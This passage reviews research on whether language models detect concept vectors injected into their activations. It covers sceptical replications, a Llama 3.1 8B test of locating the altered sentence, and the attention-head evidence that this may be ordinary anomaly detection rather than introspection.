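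That result rules out a strong reading of the claim that the model knows someone changed its activations, but the models may still detect something. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. They also argue that success on their harder test wouldn't prove introspection, because a simple rule that responds to unusually long activation vectors could also detect an injection.

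Asking a model where the injection is avoids the push towards "yes", but this objection still applies. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, added a vector to the tokens of one, and asked which it was. The model chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. It also picked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. A comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a similar test with five sentences, in which larger models did better.

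A general preference for "yes" can't explain how the model picks out the one altered sentence from ten, so the model must be using information about the injection. But right after an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. The model may just have treated that sentence as odd, as it might a sentence full of misspelled words. Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection, but note that it seems to rely on the same general mechanisms the model uses to process ordinary text.

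None of these tests of the sceptical explanation included a Claude model. In the comments on *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, its author and the *Introspection or entropy?* author agree that the sceptical results therefore can't settle what happens in Claude. It would be more useful to inject one concept into Claude and ask about another, but only Anthropic can do this.
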